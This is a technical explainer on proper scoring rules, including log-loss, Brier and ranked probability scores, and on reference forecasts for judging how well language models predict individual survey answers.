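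With three or more options, log-loss is the only proper score that is local, up to scaling and added constants. To see why, suppose the score is a smooth function f of p(y). For the score to be proper, its expected value Σₖ t(k) f(p(k)) must be smallest at p = t, among probabilities that add up to one. This requires t(k) f′(t(k)) to be the same for every option, whatever the true probabilities are. So f′(x) must be proportional to 1/x, which makes f a logarithm. This result is more than fifty years old, and *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that it holds even without assuming that f is differentiable.

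Du argues that locality is desirable because a score that lacks it can favour a forecast that gave the actual answer less probability. For example, if the answer to a five-option survey item is option 4, the forecast (0.70, 0, 0, 0.30, 0) gets a Brier score of 0.98, while the uniform forecast gets a better 0.80 despite giving option 4 a probability of only 0.20. Log-loss favours the first forecast, with scores of 1.204 and 1.609 respectively. Gneiting and Raftery consider the case for locality open to debate and point out that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores that also give credit for near misses, as scores that use the order of the options do.

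The disagreement matters less across many people than it seems to for one person. Log-loss doesn't penalise the zeros in that forecast when someone answers 4, but it penalises them as soon as one person answers 2, 3 or 5.

A more practical difference is that log-loss penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises both equally. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared forecasts of a two-option event that miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose 80 percent of a group answer yes. Forecasts of 0.90 and 0.70 both have an expected Brier score of 0.34, but the more cautious forecast has the lower expected log-loss, 0.526 against 0.545. A forecast of 0.68 is slightly further from the truth than 0.90, yet its expected log-loss is still lower, at 0.536, while its Brier score is worse, at 0.349.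 Du gives similar examples for continuous outcomes and concludes that strictly proper scores agree on which forecast is perfect but can rank imperfect ones differently.

Survey forecasts are always imperfect, and language models tend to be overconfident. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, often puts more than 0.999 on one option. If it divides the remaining 0.001 equally among four others, the log-loss is 8.29 nats when the person chose one of those four. One such miss in every ten answers adds 0.83 to the average log-loss, more than four times the gap between the uniform forecast and the perfect one in the table above. The same miss has a Brier score just under 2. A few extreme errors can therefore give a model a terrible average log-loss but an acceptable average Brier score.

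*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's criticism that log-loss has no upper limit and is very sensitive to tiny changes in a forecast. Lowering the probability of the actual answer from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 2.3 nats to the log-loss but less than 0.004 to the Brier score. It is hard to tell from a survey of a few hundred people which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, so a large part of the log-loss can depend on numbers that nobody can check.

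### What to do about zeros

If a forecast gives zero probability to an option that someone chose, the average log-loss is infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Estimating probabilities by counting 20 replies from a model often produces zeros, and a model that writes its probabilities to two decimals may write 0.00. Using a single reply as the forecast is an extreme case, because it gives zero to every option but one.

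The usual remedy is to mix each forecast with a small share ε of the uniform distribution:

new p(k) = (1 − ε) p(k) + ε / K

Mixing in 1 percent (ε = 0.01) caps the log-loss at 6.2 on a five-option item. For a reasonable forecast this changes almost nothing. The log-loss of forecast A, when the answer is 4, goes from 0.916 to 0.921. For forecasts that contain zeros, the choice of ε can determine most of the score. Imagine a model that gives only single answers on five-option items and is right 40 percent of the time. These are its average scores after mixing:

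| Share of uniform mixed in | Smallest probability | Average log-loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 5.11 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 3.73 | 1.19 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 2.78 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. With 1 percent of the uniform forecast mixed in, the model's log-loss is more than twice that of the uniform forecast alone (1.61). With 75 percent mixed in, the model beats the uniform forecast, because the option it names then gets a probability of 0.40, which is how often that option is right. Mixing in that much recalibrates the model, and the researcher has to estimate the right share from data outside the test.

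A log-loss for forecasts with zeros means little unless the researcher also reports ε, and comparing studies that used different values is risky. The researcher should fix ε before looking at the scores and apply it to every forecast in the comparison, including the non-AI ones. The worst possible log-loss also depends on the number of answer options. With ε = 0.01, the smallest probability is 0.005 on a yes-no item, which gives a worst log-loss of 5.3, and 0.001 on a ten-option item, which gives 6.9.

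Another remedy is clipping, which raises any probability below some minimum to that minimum. Unless the researcher rescales them, clipped probabilities add up to more than one, so an overconfident forecast gains probability on some options without losing any on others. Mixing avoids this but has a tiny flaw, which is that the ideal forecast before mixing is slightly more extreme than the truth. With forecast A as the truth and ε = 0.01, the ideal starting value for option 4 is 0.402 instead of 0.400, a negligible difference.

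### Different scales for the Brier score

Two papers can report different Brier scores for the same forecasts if they use different formulas. Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2. For yes-no events, many people use only the squared error on "yes", which is half the original score and runs from 0 to 1. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25 on this scale and 0.50 on Brier's. In the Python library scikit-learn, *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* uses the 0-to-1 scale by default for two classes and the 0-to-2 scale for more.

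Another version divides Brier's sum by the number of options. Machete uses it, and so does *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on forecasts of real-world events. This division turns forecast A's score of 0.475 into 0.095, which looks excellent to anyone expecting the usual scale.

On a single item, these choices don't affect which forecast scores better, but they can when a study averages over items with different numbers of options. Dividing by the number of options makes the worst possible score 1 on a yes-no item but only 0.2 on a ten-option item, so errors on items with many options count for much less. The default in scikit-learn has a milder version of the same problem, because it halves the weight of yes-no items relative to all others.

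On Brier's own scale, questions with more answer options have worse scores. The uniform forecast gets 0.50 with two options, 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten, and its log-loss rises from 0.69 to 1.61 to 2.30. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. A Brier score of 0.6 on one survey and 0.7 on another is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

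### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor average score can mean that the personas contain little information about people's answers, or that the model turns useful information into badly calibrated probabilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate these in 1973. To apply it to a survey item, put people who received the same forecast into one group. Write w(g) for group g's share of all people, p(g, k) for the forecast it received, f(g, k) for the share of the group that chose option k, and f(k) for the share of everyone who did. The average Brier score is then reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

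reliability = Σ w(g) [p(g, k) − f(g, k)]², summed over groups and options

resolution = Σ w(g) [f(g, k) − f(k)]², summed over groups and options

uncertainty = 1 − Σₖ f(k)²

Reliability measures how far the forecasts are from each group's actual answers, so despite its name, a larger number is worse. Resolution measures how much the groups' actual answers differ from the overall answers, and a larger number is better. Uncertainty depends only on the item and the people, and equals the score from forecasting the population distribution for everyone.

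Suppose an invented item has the options "agree", "neither" and "disagree", and there are two personas with 500 people each. The first group's answers split 60–20–20, and the model forecasts (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The second group's answers split 40–20–40, and the model forecasts (0.20, 0.10, 0.70). Across all 1,000 people the split is 50–20–30. Reliability is 0.10, resolution 0.02 and uncertainty 0.62, so the Brier score is 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.62 = 0.70.

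The model has the direction of the difference right, but it exaggerates it so much that the population distribution would have scored better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the same three terms come from comparing the average scores of three forecasts: the original ones, a recalibrated version, and one reference forecast for everybody. In this example they are:

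| Forecast | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecasts | 0.70 | 1.151 |
| Recalibrated: each group's real shares | 0.60 | 1.003 |
| Population distribution for everyone | 0.62 | 1.030 |

Reliability is the gap between the model's forecasts and the recalibrated ones. Resolution is the gap between the population distribution and the recalibrated forecasts. For log-loss, the same method gives terms of 0.148 and 0.027. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits this way, for any number of options.

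Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar pattern in real data. The decision models' forecasts were about as informative about each person as those from a regression on the same profile, but were poorly calibrated.

Murphy's split needs large groups of people with the same forecast, and detailed personas produce few such groups. If every person gets a slightly different forecast, each group has one member, and the group shares are just that person's answer. Resolution then takes its largest possible value even if the forecasts are worthless. Moderately small groups also inflate resolution, but less. With 20 people per group in the example above, chance alone would add about 0.03 to the resolution, more than its true value of 0.02.

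Researchers often merge similar forecasts into bins to get larger groups. Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score, because the forecasts within a bin still differ. Researchers can instead recalibrate the forecasts with a regression, preferably fitted on other people's data, and compare average scores as in the table.

### When everyone gets the same forecast

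Suppose a model ignores the personas and returns the same forecast p for everyone. If a share f(k) of the people chose option k, the average log-loss is

−Σₖ f(k) ln p(k) = entropy of f + Kullback-Leibler divergence from f to p

This formula contains only the answer shares, so reshuffling the answers among the people would leave the score unchanged. The entropy is fixed, and the rest of the score measures how well the forecast fits the population. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* states the general result that choosing a distribution to minimise the total score over a dataset is the same as minimising the distribution's divergence from the observed frequencies. In Bröcker's terms, a forecast that never varies has zero resolution.

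A strictly proper score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can tell people apart, even when the score is averaged over individual people. In the five-option example, the average log-loss is 1.609 for the uniform forecast and 1.415 for forecast A, and a model could achieve that whole improvement by knowing only how the public as a whole answers.

Brier had already shown that the best constant forecast under his score is the observed frequencies f(k), which score 1 − Σₖ f(k)². In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so always forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. The improvement of 0.23 must come from distinguishing wet occasions from dry ones, since no constant forecast could have scored below 0.42.

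Survey researchers can run a similar check by replacing each person's forecast with the model's average forecast for that item. In the two-persona example, the average forecast is (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). Using it for everyone lowers the Brier score from 0.70 to 0.64, so it predicts individuals better than the model's separate forecasts for each persona. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), a study of the decision model Jev, used the mean forecast for everyone as the control in one of its comparisons. A better fit to the population average can't by itself explain an improvement over that control.

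A poor fit to the population can also hide information about individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė traced the decision models' poor scores mainly to their average forecasts, which differed from how the employees answered overall. Shifting every forecast by the same amount to correct that average would improve the mean Brier score across employees, though not necessarily each employee's score. It would add no information about how employees differ.

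## Which scores respect the order of the answers?

Log-loss and the Brier score treat the answer options as an unordered list, so they penalise a near miss as much as a miss at the far end of the scale. Forecast A from the examples above, (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25), and a new forecast C, (0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.40, 0.05), contain the same five probabilities in a different order. If the person answers 4, both forecasts have a log-loss of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.475, even though A puts 0.45 on the neighbouring options 3 and 5 and C puts 0.45 on the more distant options 1 and 2.

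Several scores take the order of the answers into account, but some of the most intuitive ones are improper. They give overconfident forecasts better scores than honest ones, which matters when the forecasts come from language models.

### The ranked probability score

The meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed the ranked probability score (RPS) in 1969. It splits an ordered item into a series of yes-no questions. A five-point item has four: is the answer 1, is it 2 or lower, is it 3 or lower, and is it 4 or lower? The forecast's probability of "yes" at cutoff k is the cumulative probability P(k) = p(1) + … + p(k). The RPS adds up the squared errors:

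RPS = Σ [P(k) − O(k)]², summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Here O(k) is 1 if the person's answer is k or lower and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 4, the calculation for the two forecasts is:

| Question | O(k) | P(k) in A | P(k) in C | Squared error, A | Squared error, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1? | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 2 or lower? | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2025 |
| 3 or lower? | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1225 | 0.3025 |
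| 4 or lower? | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| RPS | | | | 0.21 | 0.57 |

A lower RPS is better, so A scores much better than C. Many papers divide the sum by K − 1, which gives 0.0525 for A and 0.1425 for C.

Murphy proved in 1969 that the RPS is strictly proper. Each term is a Brier score for a yes-no question, on the 0-to-1 scale. If T(k) is the true share of people who answer k or lower, the expected RPS is

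Σ [P(k) − T(k)]² + Σ T(k) [1 − T(k)]

The forecaster can change only the first sum, which is zero when every cumulative probability is right. Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each option, so only the true distribution makes this sum zero. With two options there is a single cutoff, and the RPS equals the 0-to-1 Brier score.

The next table compares average scores when the answers follow A's probabilities. Forecast B is the overconfident one from earlier, which puts 0.95 on option 4.

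| Forecast | Average log-loss | Average Brier score | Average RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the true shares) | 1.415 | 0.725 | 0.59 |
| Uniform | 1.609 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B (0.95 on option 4) | 2.645 | 1.127 | 0.76 |
| C (A's probabilities rearranged) | 1.806 | 0.825 | 0.80 |

All three scores rank A first, as strictly proper scores must, but they rank B and C differently. Log-loss and the Brier score rank B last because it is far too confident, while the RPS ranks C last because it puts too much probability towards the wrong end of the scale. Of the 60 percent of people who don't answer 4, three-quarters answer 3 or 5, so most of B's misses are off by only one point and the RPS penalises them lightly. A study that reports only the RPS can therefore make an overconfident model look better than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the RPS as their main score but also reported log-loss.

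The RPS can't exceed K − 1, so a forecast that gives zero probability to the person's answer still gets a finite score, and the researcher doesn't need to mix in a uniform distribution. The RPS also works for models that return only a single answer, which is treated as a forecast with all the probability on one option. Its RPS is then its distance from the person's answer in scale points. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about the continuous version of the score, which they recommend for directly comparing probabilities with single predictions. However, even the best single answer can score worse than a uniform forecast. When the answers follow A, the best single answer is 4, and its average RPS is 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the uniform forecast.

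Forecasts made by counting replies need a small correction. With n replies, sampling noise raises the expected RPS by Σ P(k) [1 − P(k)] / n, where P(k) comes from the model's own probabilities. For a model whose true forecast is A, the noise from 20 replies adds 0.03 to a score of 0.59. That is small next to the differences in the table, but it could change which of two closely scored models ranks higher if one is scored from 20 replies and the other returns its probabilities directly.

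### Squared error on numbered options

Another way to use the order is to number the options from 1 to K and compute a squared error. Researchers call this ordinal mean squared error, but they use the name for two different calculations, only one of which is proper.

One version uses the forecast's mean, m = Σ k p(k), and scores it as (m − y)². For answer 4, A has a mean of 3.7 and scores 0.09, while C has a mean of 2.8 and scores 1.44. The expected score is the variance of the real answers plus the squared gap between m and their true mean. The true distribution therefore gets the best expected score, but so does every other forecast with the same mean. For example, certainty on 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 both have a mean of 3, so they score the same whatever the person answers. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, note that a forecast can even give zero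 probability to everything that might happen and still score as well as the true distribution.

The squared error of the mean is therefore proper for the mean, but not strictly proper for the distribution. It is adequate if only averages matter. For instance, Wei and Zhu's method for correcting a population average uses just each person's predicted mean. The score is unsuitable for testing whether a model correctly predicts how widely the answers vary or whether opinion on an item is polarised.

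The other version computes the squared error for every option and averages over the forecast:

Σ p(k) (k − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of the forecast

For answer 4, this gives 0.09 + 1.21 = 1.30 for A and 1.44 + 1.76 = 3.20 for C. This ranking looks sensible, which may be why it is easy to miss the problem that the added variance penalizes uncertainty even when the uncertainty is justified. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale. The correct forecast is uniform and has an expected score of 4, of which 2 comes from the spread of the real answers and 2 from the forecast's variance. A forecast that puts all its probability on option 3 scores better, with an expected score of 2. Bröcker and Smith use this decomposition to show that the score is improper. Gneiting and Raftery found statisticians using the same quantity as the "predictive model choice criterion", and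 pointed out that the best strategy under it is to report the mean with complete certainty.

The two versions can differ only in the order of operations in a script. If a researcher asks a model the same question 20 times, averaging the replies and then squaring the error gives the proper version, apart from some sampling noise. Squaring each reply's error and then averaging gives the improper one. A researcher who tunes the temperature on the improper score will tend to choose a setting at which the model always gives the same reply.

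### Expected distance to the answer

Replacing the squared error with the plain distance gives a score in scale points:

expected distance = Σ p(k) |k − y|

For answer 4, the distance from the forecast to the person's answer is 0.80 for A and 1.30 for C. People often call this the earth-mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance. Chen and colleagues report it under that name, alongside log-loss and the Brier score.

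Expected distance, where lower is better, fails in the same way as the averaged squared error. When answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, the correct uniform forecast has an expected score of 1.6, while putting all the probability on option 3 scores 1.2. When answers follow A's probabilities, A averages 1.18, the overconfident forecast B averages 0.84, and putting all the probability on option 4 does best, with 0.80.

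This happens because the score is an average of the scores for putting all the probability on each option, weighted by the forecast's own probabilities. A weighted average can't be better than its best component, so the best strategy is always to put all the probability on one option. For expected distance, that option is the median answer. The average probability given to the actual answer is improper for the same reason.

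The problem arises when a researcher measures the earth-mover's distance from a forecast to each person's answer and then averages over people. It does not arise when the researcher compares two whole distributions, such as the simulated and real answers of a population, because that distance is zero only when the distributions match.

A correction makes the score strictly proper. Draw two answers independently from the forecast, compute their expected distance from each other, and subtract half of it:

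RPS = Σ p(k) |k − y| − ½ Σ Σ p(j) p(k) |j − k|

The result equals the RPS. It is 0.80 − 0.59 = 0.21 for A and 1.30 − 0.73 = 0.57 for C, matching the table of cutoffs. With evenly spread answers, the honest forecast now has an expected score of 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, while a forecast that is certain of 3 stays at 1.2 because it has no spread to subtract.

The same formula produces other scores if the distance between options changes. If any two different options are 1 apart, it gives half the Brier score. For A, this is 0.60 − 0.3625 = 0.2375, half of 0.475. The Brier score and the RPS differ only in the distance used between options. If the distance is (j − k)², the formula gives the squared error of the mean, 1.30 − 1.21 = 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery show that raising the distance to any power above 0 and below 2 gives a strictly proper score, while a power of exactly 2 gives a score that is proper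 but not strictly proper.

Some attempts to improve the RPS make it improper. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends the RPS for grading medical images but objects to what *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls its "hidden preference for symmetric predictions". Suppose the answer is 3. The forecast (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0) has an RPS of 0.125, while (0, 0, 0.50, 0.50, 0) has 0.25, although both give the answer a probability of 0.50 and have the same expected distance from it.

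Galdran's replacement sums the absolute gaps between the cumulative probabilities and the outcome, then squares the total. For a single answer, that total is the expected distance, so the replacement brings back the original fault. With evenly spread answers and before any rescaling, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 2.67, which is worse than the 2 for certainty on 3. The asymmetry Galdran objected to in the score it replaces is a smaller problem, because it affects how the penalty falls on individual cases but still gives the true distribution the best average.

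### Should a near miss cost less?

Not everyone agrees that a score should use the order of the answers. The best-developed arguments come from football forecasting, where a home win, a draw and an away win form a three-point scale. *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) reviewed nine studies that had scored football forecasts and found that none had used a score that respects this order. Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and decided by intuition which forecast should score better. Of the scores they compared, only the ranked probability score (RPS) gave the better score to their chosen forecast in all five matches.

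Two of the matches, both home wins, are relevant to surveys. In one, both forecasts gave the home win 0.60. One forecast gave the draw 0.30 and the away win 0.10, and the other reversed these, which is the same situation as with A and C. Log-loss and the Brier score each score the two forecasts equally, but the RPS, divided by K − 1, is 0.085 for the forecast that gave the draw 0.30 and 0.125 for the other.

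The other match is harder to judge. The forecasts were (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.10, 0.35). Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first, even though it gave less probability to the actual result, a home win, because it was much surer that the home team would not lose. They admitted this was their most controversial case and defended their choice with the example of a gambler who bets against an away win.

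In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), Wheatcroft rejects the whole method because one result can't show which of two forecasts is better. Wheatcroft also found an awkward case for the RPS in a variant of the controversial match, with forecasts of (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Even if a home win is certain, the RPS favours the first forecast, which gave it only 0.57, because the score gives credit for probability placed on a draw that could not occur. For the gambler, Wheatcroft suggests turning the forecast into a yes-no forecast of an away win and scoring that separately.

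Wheatcroft then used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 matches to test which score is quickest to identify a perfect forecaster. For each simulated match, one set of odds served as the true probabilities, and the result was drawn at random from them. The perfect forecaster reported these probabilities, and a rival reported a similar set from another match. Log-loss identified the perfect forecaster most often. When the rival's probabilities were very close to the true ones, the Brier score came next and the RPS last. When they were further off, the Brier score and the RPS did about equally well.

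This result is close to a mathematical certainty. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, the best way to find out which is to compare the probabilities they gave to the observed results, and the difference in their total log-loss is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. The experiment does show that the RPS requires more respondents than log-loss to tell A and C apart on a five-point item. Based on the means and variances of the score differences, it requires about 12 percent more for the same reliability when A gives the true answer shares, and about 76 percent more when C does.

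No forecast of survey answers is exactly right, however, and Wheatcroft left the choice between imperfect forecasts to future work. That choice depends on which errors matter. Survey analysts routinely merge options, for instance by counting answers of 4 and 5 as agreement, and a forecast that confuses 4 with 5 then doesn't affect the result. The RPS is the sum of the Brier scores for every split of the scale into a lower and an upper part, so it suits a benchmark whose users will split the scale in different ways. When the researcher knows the split in advance, Wheatcroft's advice to score the forecast derived for that split is better.

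According to Wheatcroft, Murphy recommended in 1970 that forecasters of ordered outcomes should at least report the ranked probability score (RPS) alongside the Brier score, while José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count. Researchers have largely followed Murphy's recommendation. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) still describes the RPS as the conventional score for ordered sporting results. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses it for a four-step confidence scale because log-loss and the Brier score treat all mistakes as equally wrong. The RPS is the better main score for ordered survey items, and reporting log-loss with it exposes extreme overconfidence.

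### Spacing, scale length and "don't know"

The RPS gives every cutoff the same weight, which treats neighbouring options as equally far apart when they may not be. On the receptionist's item about trust in the local newspaper, the step from "a fair amount" to "not much" separates trust from distrust and arguably matters more than the one from "not much" to "not at all". A researcher can multiply each cutoff's squared error by a weight, and the score remains strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. The receptionist forecast (0.10, 0.45, 0.35, 0.10) has an RPS of 0.32 when the answer is "not much", and doubling the weight of the middle cutoff raises it to 0.63. If the researcher keeps only the middle cutoff, as Kim and Lee in effect did when they reduced items to two sides, the score is still proper but ignores how each side's probability is divided among its options.

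Squared errors depend more on spacing because the gaps are squared. Log-loss doesn't depend on spacing, and coding the options in the wrong order doesn't change it. That mistake can affect the other scores, so before computing them it is worth checking that "neither" hasn't ended up after "strongly agree" in the data file.

RPS also tends to be larger on items with more answer options. The worst possible score is 1 on a yes-no item, 4 on a five-point item and 9 on a ten-point item, so a plain average over items mostly reflects those with longer scales. Even a perfect forecast of evenly spread answers averages 0.25, 0.80 and 1.65 on these three scales. Dividing by K − 1 gives 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18, which are close enough to average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided by K − 1 because their survey mixed five-point and seven-point items. For squared errors, the divisor is (K − 1)². Dividing assumes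 that the two ends of a scale are equally far apart on every item, so one step on a ten-point scale is a smaller error than one step on a five-point scale.

As with the Brier score, a paper should state which version of the formula it uses. The square belongs outside the running sum of probabilities, but Wheatcroft's 2019 preprint prints it inside, which defines a different score.

The RPS can't handle "don't know" directly. If only the views of people with an opinion matter, it is acceptable to drop the people who gave this answer and rescale the forecast's other probabilities. Otherwise, a two-part score works. Let d be the forecast's probability of "don't know". If the person says "don't know", the score is (1 − d)². If the person picks a point on the scale, the score is d² plus the RPS of the remaining probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose d is 0.10 and the other 0.90 is divided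 in the same proportions as forecast A. The score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22 for answer 4 and 0.81 for "don't know". Both parts reward honest probabilities, so the total is strictly proper.

A more general solution is to define how far "don't know" is from each of the other options. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) treats the possible outcomes as points in a network and measures the distance between them as if each link were an electrical resistor. The resulting score is the RPS if the points form a chain, and the Brier score divided by the number of options if every point is linked to every other. The score is strictly proper for any connected network, so "don't know" could be an extra point linked to the midpoint of the scale. That would put it one step from "neither" and three steps from either end of a five-point scale.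 However, this treats people who don't know as nearly neutral, and some of them may not want to say.

### Measures for single answers

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a single predicted answer and the real one. Whether it is proper depends on how the researcher derives that prediction from the forecast. The median minimises the expected distance, so the absolute error of the forecast's median is proper, though not strictly. The absolute error of the most probable option is improper. Suppose the true probabilities of options 1 to 5 are (0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.30). The most probable option is 1, which is 2.10 points from the answer on average. The median is 4, which is 1.50 points away on average, so a forecast that falsely makes 4 the most probable option has a lower expected error than a forecast of the true probabilities. Hilfiker and colleagues show that the equivalent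 measure for networks, the distance from the top-ranked point to the true one, is also improper.

Quadratic weighted kappa is another common choice for ordered categories. Galdran names it as one of the standard measures for single predictions. It compares the squared errors with those that would result from shuffling the predictions among the people:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error after shuffling)

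Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that gives everyone the same answer, because shuffling that model's predictions changes nothing. A model therefore gets no credit for predicting the population's average answer for everyone, which is an advantage over most of the scores above.

However, kappa rewards exaggerated predictions. Suppose the personas explain 10 percent of the variance in an item's answers, and a model predicts the correct average for each persona. Ignoring rounding to whole scale points, its kappa is 0.18, and its mean squared error is 0.90 times the variance of the answers. If each prediction is moved 3.2 times as far from the overall average, kappa rises to 0.32, but the mean squared error rises to 1.37 times the variance, which is worse than predicting the overall average for everyone. The model in the earlier two-persona example exaggerated in this way.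 Kappa is useful for describing how well two sets of answers agree, but a researcher should not use it to select a model or a prompt.

### Comparison of the scores

The table covers forecasts of one person's answer to an item with K options, before any division for scale length.

| Score | Strictly proper? | Uses the order? | Bounded? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | Yes | No | No | Next to the RPS, to expose extreme overconfidence; state how zeros were handled |
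| Brier score | Yes | No | Yes, 0 to 2 | Options without an order, such as vote choice |
| RPS | Yes | Yes | Yes, 0 to K − 1 | Main score for ordered items |
| Squared error of the forecast's mean | No, but proper | Yes, with numbered options | Yes, 0 to (K − 1)² | When only average answers matter |
| Squared error averaged over the forecast | No, improper | Yes, with numbered options | Yes, 0 to (K − 1)² | Never for probability forecasts |
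| Expected distance to the answer | No, improper | Yes | Yes, 0 to K − 1 | Never for probability forecasts; use the RPS |
| Absolute error of the forecast's median | No, but proper | Yes | Yes, 0 to K − 1 | When a single answer per person is needed |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | No, improper | Yes, with numbered options | Yes, −1 to 1 | Describing agreement between two sets of single answers |

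## What must a forecast beat, and how good could it be?

A score depends on how predictable an item is as well as how good the forecast is. If 95 percent of people answer yes to a question, forecasting 95 percent for everybody gives an average Brier score of 0.095. If people split evenly, forecasting 50 percent for everybody gives 0.50. A score of 0.30 would therefore be bad on the first item and very good on the second. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to score a simpler forecast on the same people and items, and to estimate how well anyone could have done.

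### Reference forecasts

These are the usual references, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Reference | What it predicts for each person | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same probability for every option | None |
| Population distribution | The answer shares among other respondents | Other people's answers to the item |
| Item mean | The average answer of other respondents | Other people's answers to the item |
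| Demographic lookup table | The answer shares among other people with similar demographics | Other people's answers and demographics |
| Regression on the persona fields | Probabilities from a statistical model trained on the facts in the personas | Other people's answers and persona fields |
| The person's own earlier answer | What this person answered last time | An earlier answer to the same item |

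The natural baseline for a probability forecast is the population distribution of answers, and for a single predicted number it is the item mean. Neither baseline uses any information about the individual.

The more fields a lookup table uses, the fewer people match on all of them. Chen and colleagues grouped General Social Survey respondents by degree, race, sex and political views. When fewer than 20 people shared a combination, they used everyone with the same degree and race, and then everyone who had answered the item. A regression can use all the fields without exact matches. Chen and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 300 decision trees. They fitted every reference on half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

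That separation matters in small surveys. With 30 respondents, answer shares that include the person's own answer have an expected Brier score about 3 percent lower than the true population shares, while shares from the other 29 people score about 3 percent higher. A bias of this size can hide the entire improvement from a persona.

### Skill

Skill expresses a score as an improvement on a reference:

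skill = 100 × (1 − average score of the forecast / average score of the reference)

A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. In the earlier example with two personas, the model's Brier score was 0.70 and the reference, the population distribution, scored 0.62, so the model's skill was −13 percent. A lookup table with each group's real answer shares scored 0.60, a skill of 3 percent, and no forecast could do better using only those two personas. Against the uniform forecast, which scores 0.667, the same lookup table has a skill of 10 percent, so a skill figure can't be interpreted unless the paper names the reference.

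The scores have to be averaged across people before dividing, because averaging each person's skill instead would give enormous weight to people whose answers the reference predicted almost perfectly.

### Are references that use human answers fair?

Some researchers think it is unfair to compare language models with most of these references. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models the survey histories of Dutch panel members and had them predict the same people's later answers. They did not use the most common answer or the answers of demographic groups as baselines, calling these "oracle references", because someone predicting a new question has no answers to it yet. Their baseline was GPT-5.4 without a persona, which they asked each question 500 times. *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) makes a practical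 version of the same argument. Random forests trained on larger datasets were slightly more accurate than language models, but the language models needed no training data.

The objection is reasonable when someone is choosing a tool for a question nobody has asked, but weak for imputation, where other respondents' answers are already in the file. Even for a new question, a pilot survey of 30 people is enough to estimate the population distribution with the small loss of accuracy described above.

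The objection misses the purpose of the reference when the claim is about individuals. In one of Jia and colleagues' two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 48 percent of answers without a persona and 53 percent with its best persona. The persona may have helped the model tell respondents apart, or it may have moved the model's answers closer to what Dutch people usually say. Comparing the model with the most common human answer would help separate these explanations. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a test like this already includes the human answers.

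### Twin-2K-500 and normalised accuracy

One set of digital twins shows how much the choice of reference matters. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Participants answered in four waves in early 2025, and the last wave repeated 88 questions from the earlier ones. Most of the repeated questions come from classic experiments on biased judgement or from a survey about buying 40 products. The researchers built each twin from the person's other answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini predict the person's answers to the 88 repeated questions.

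For yes-no questions, accuracy was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For numerical answers it was

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of possible answers

The twins averaged 71.72 percent accuracy over 17 tasks. When the participants answered again in the last wave, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72 percent, so the twins reached about 88 percent of human retest accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing answers at random had an accuracy of 59.17 percent, or 72 percent of retest accuracy.

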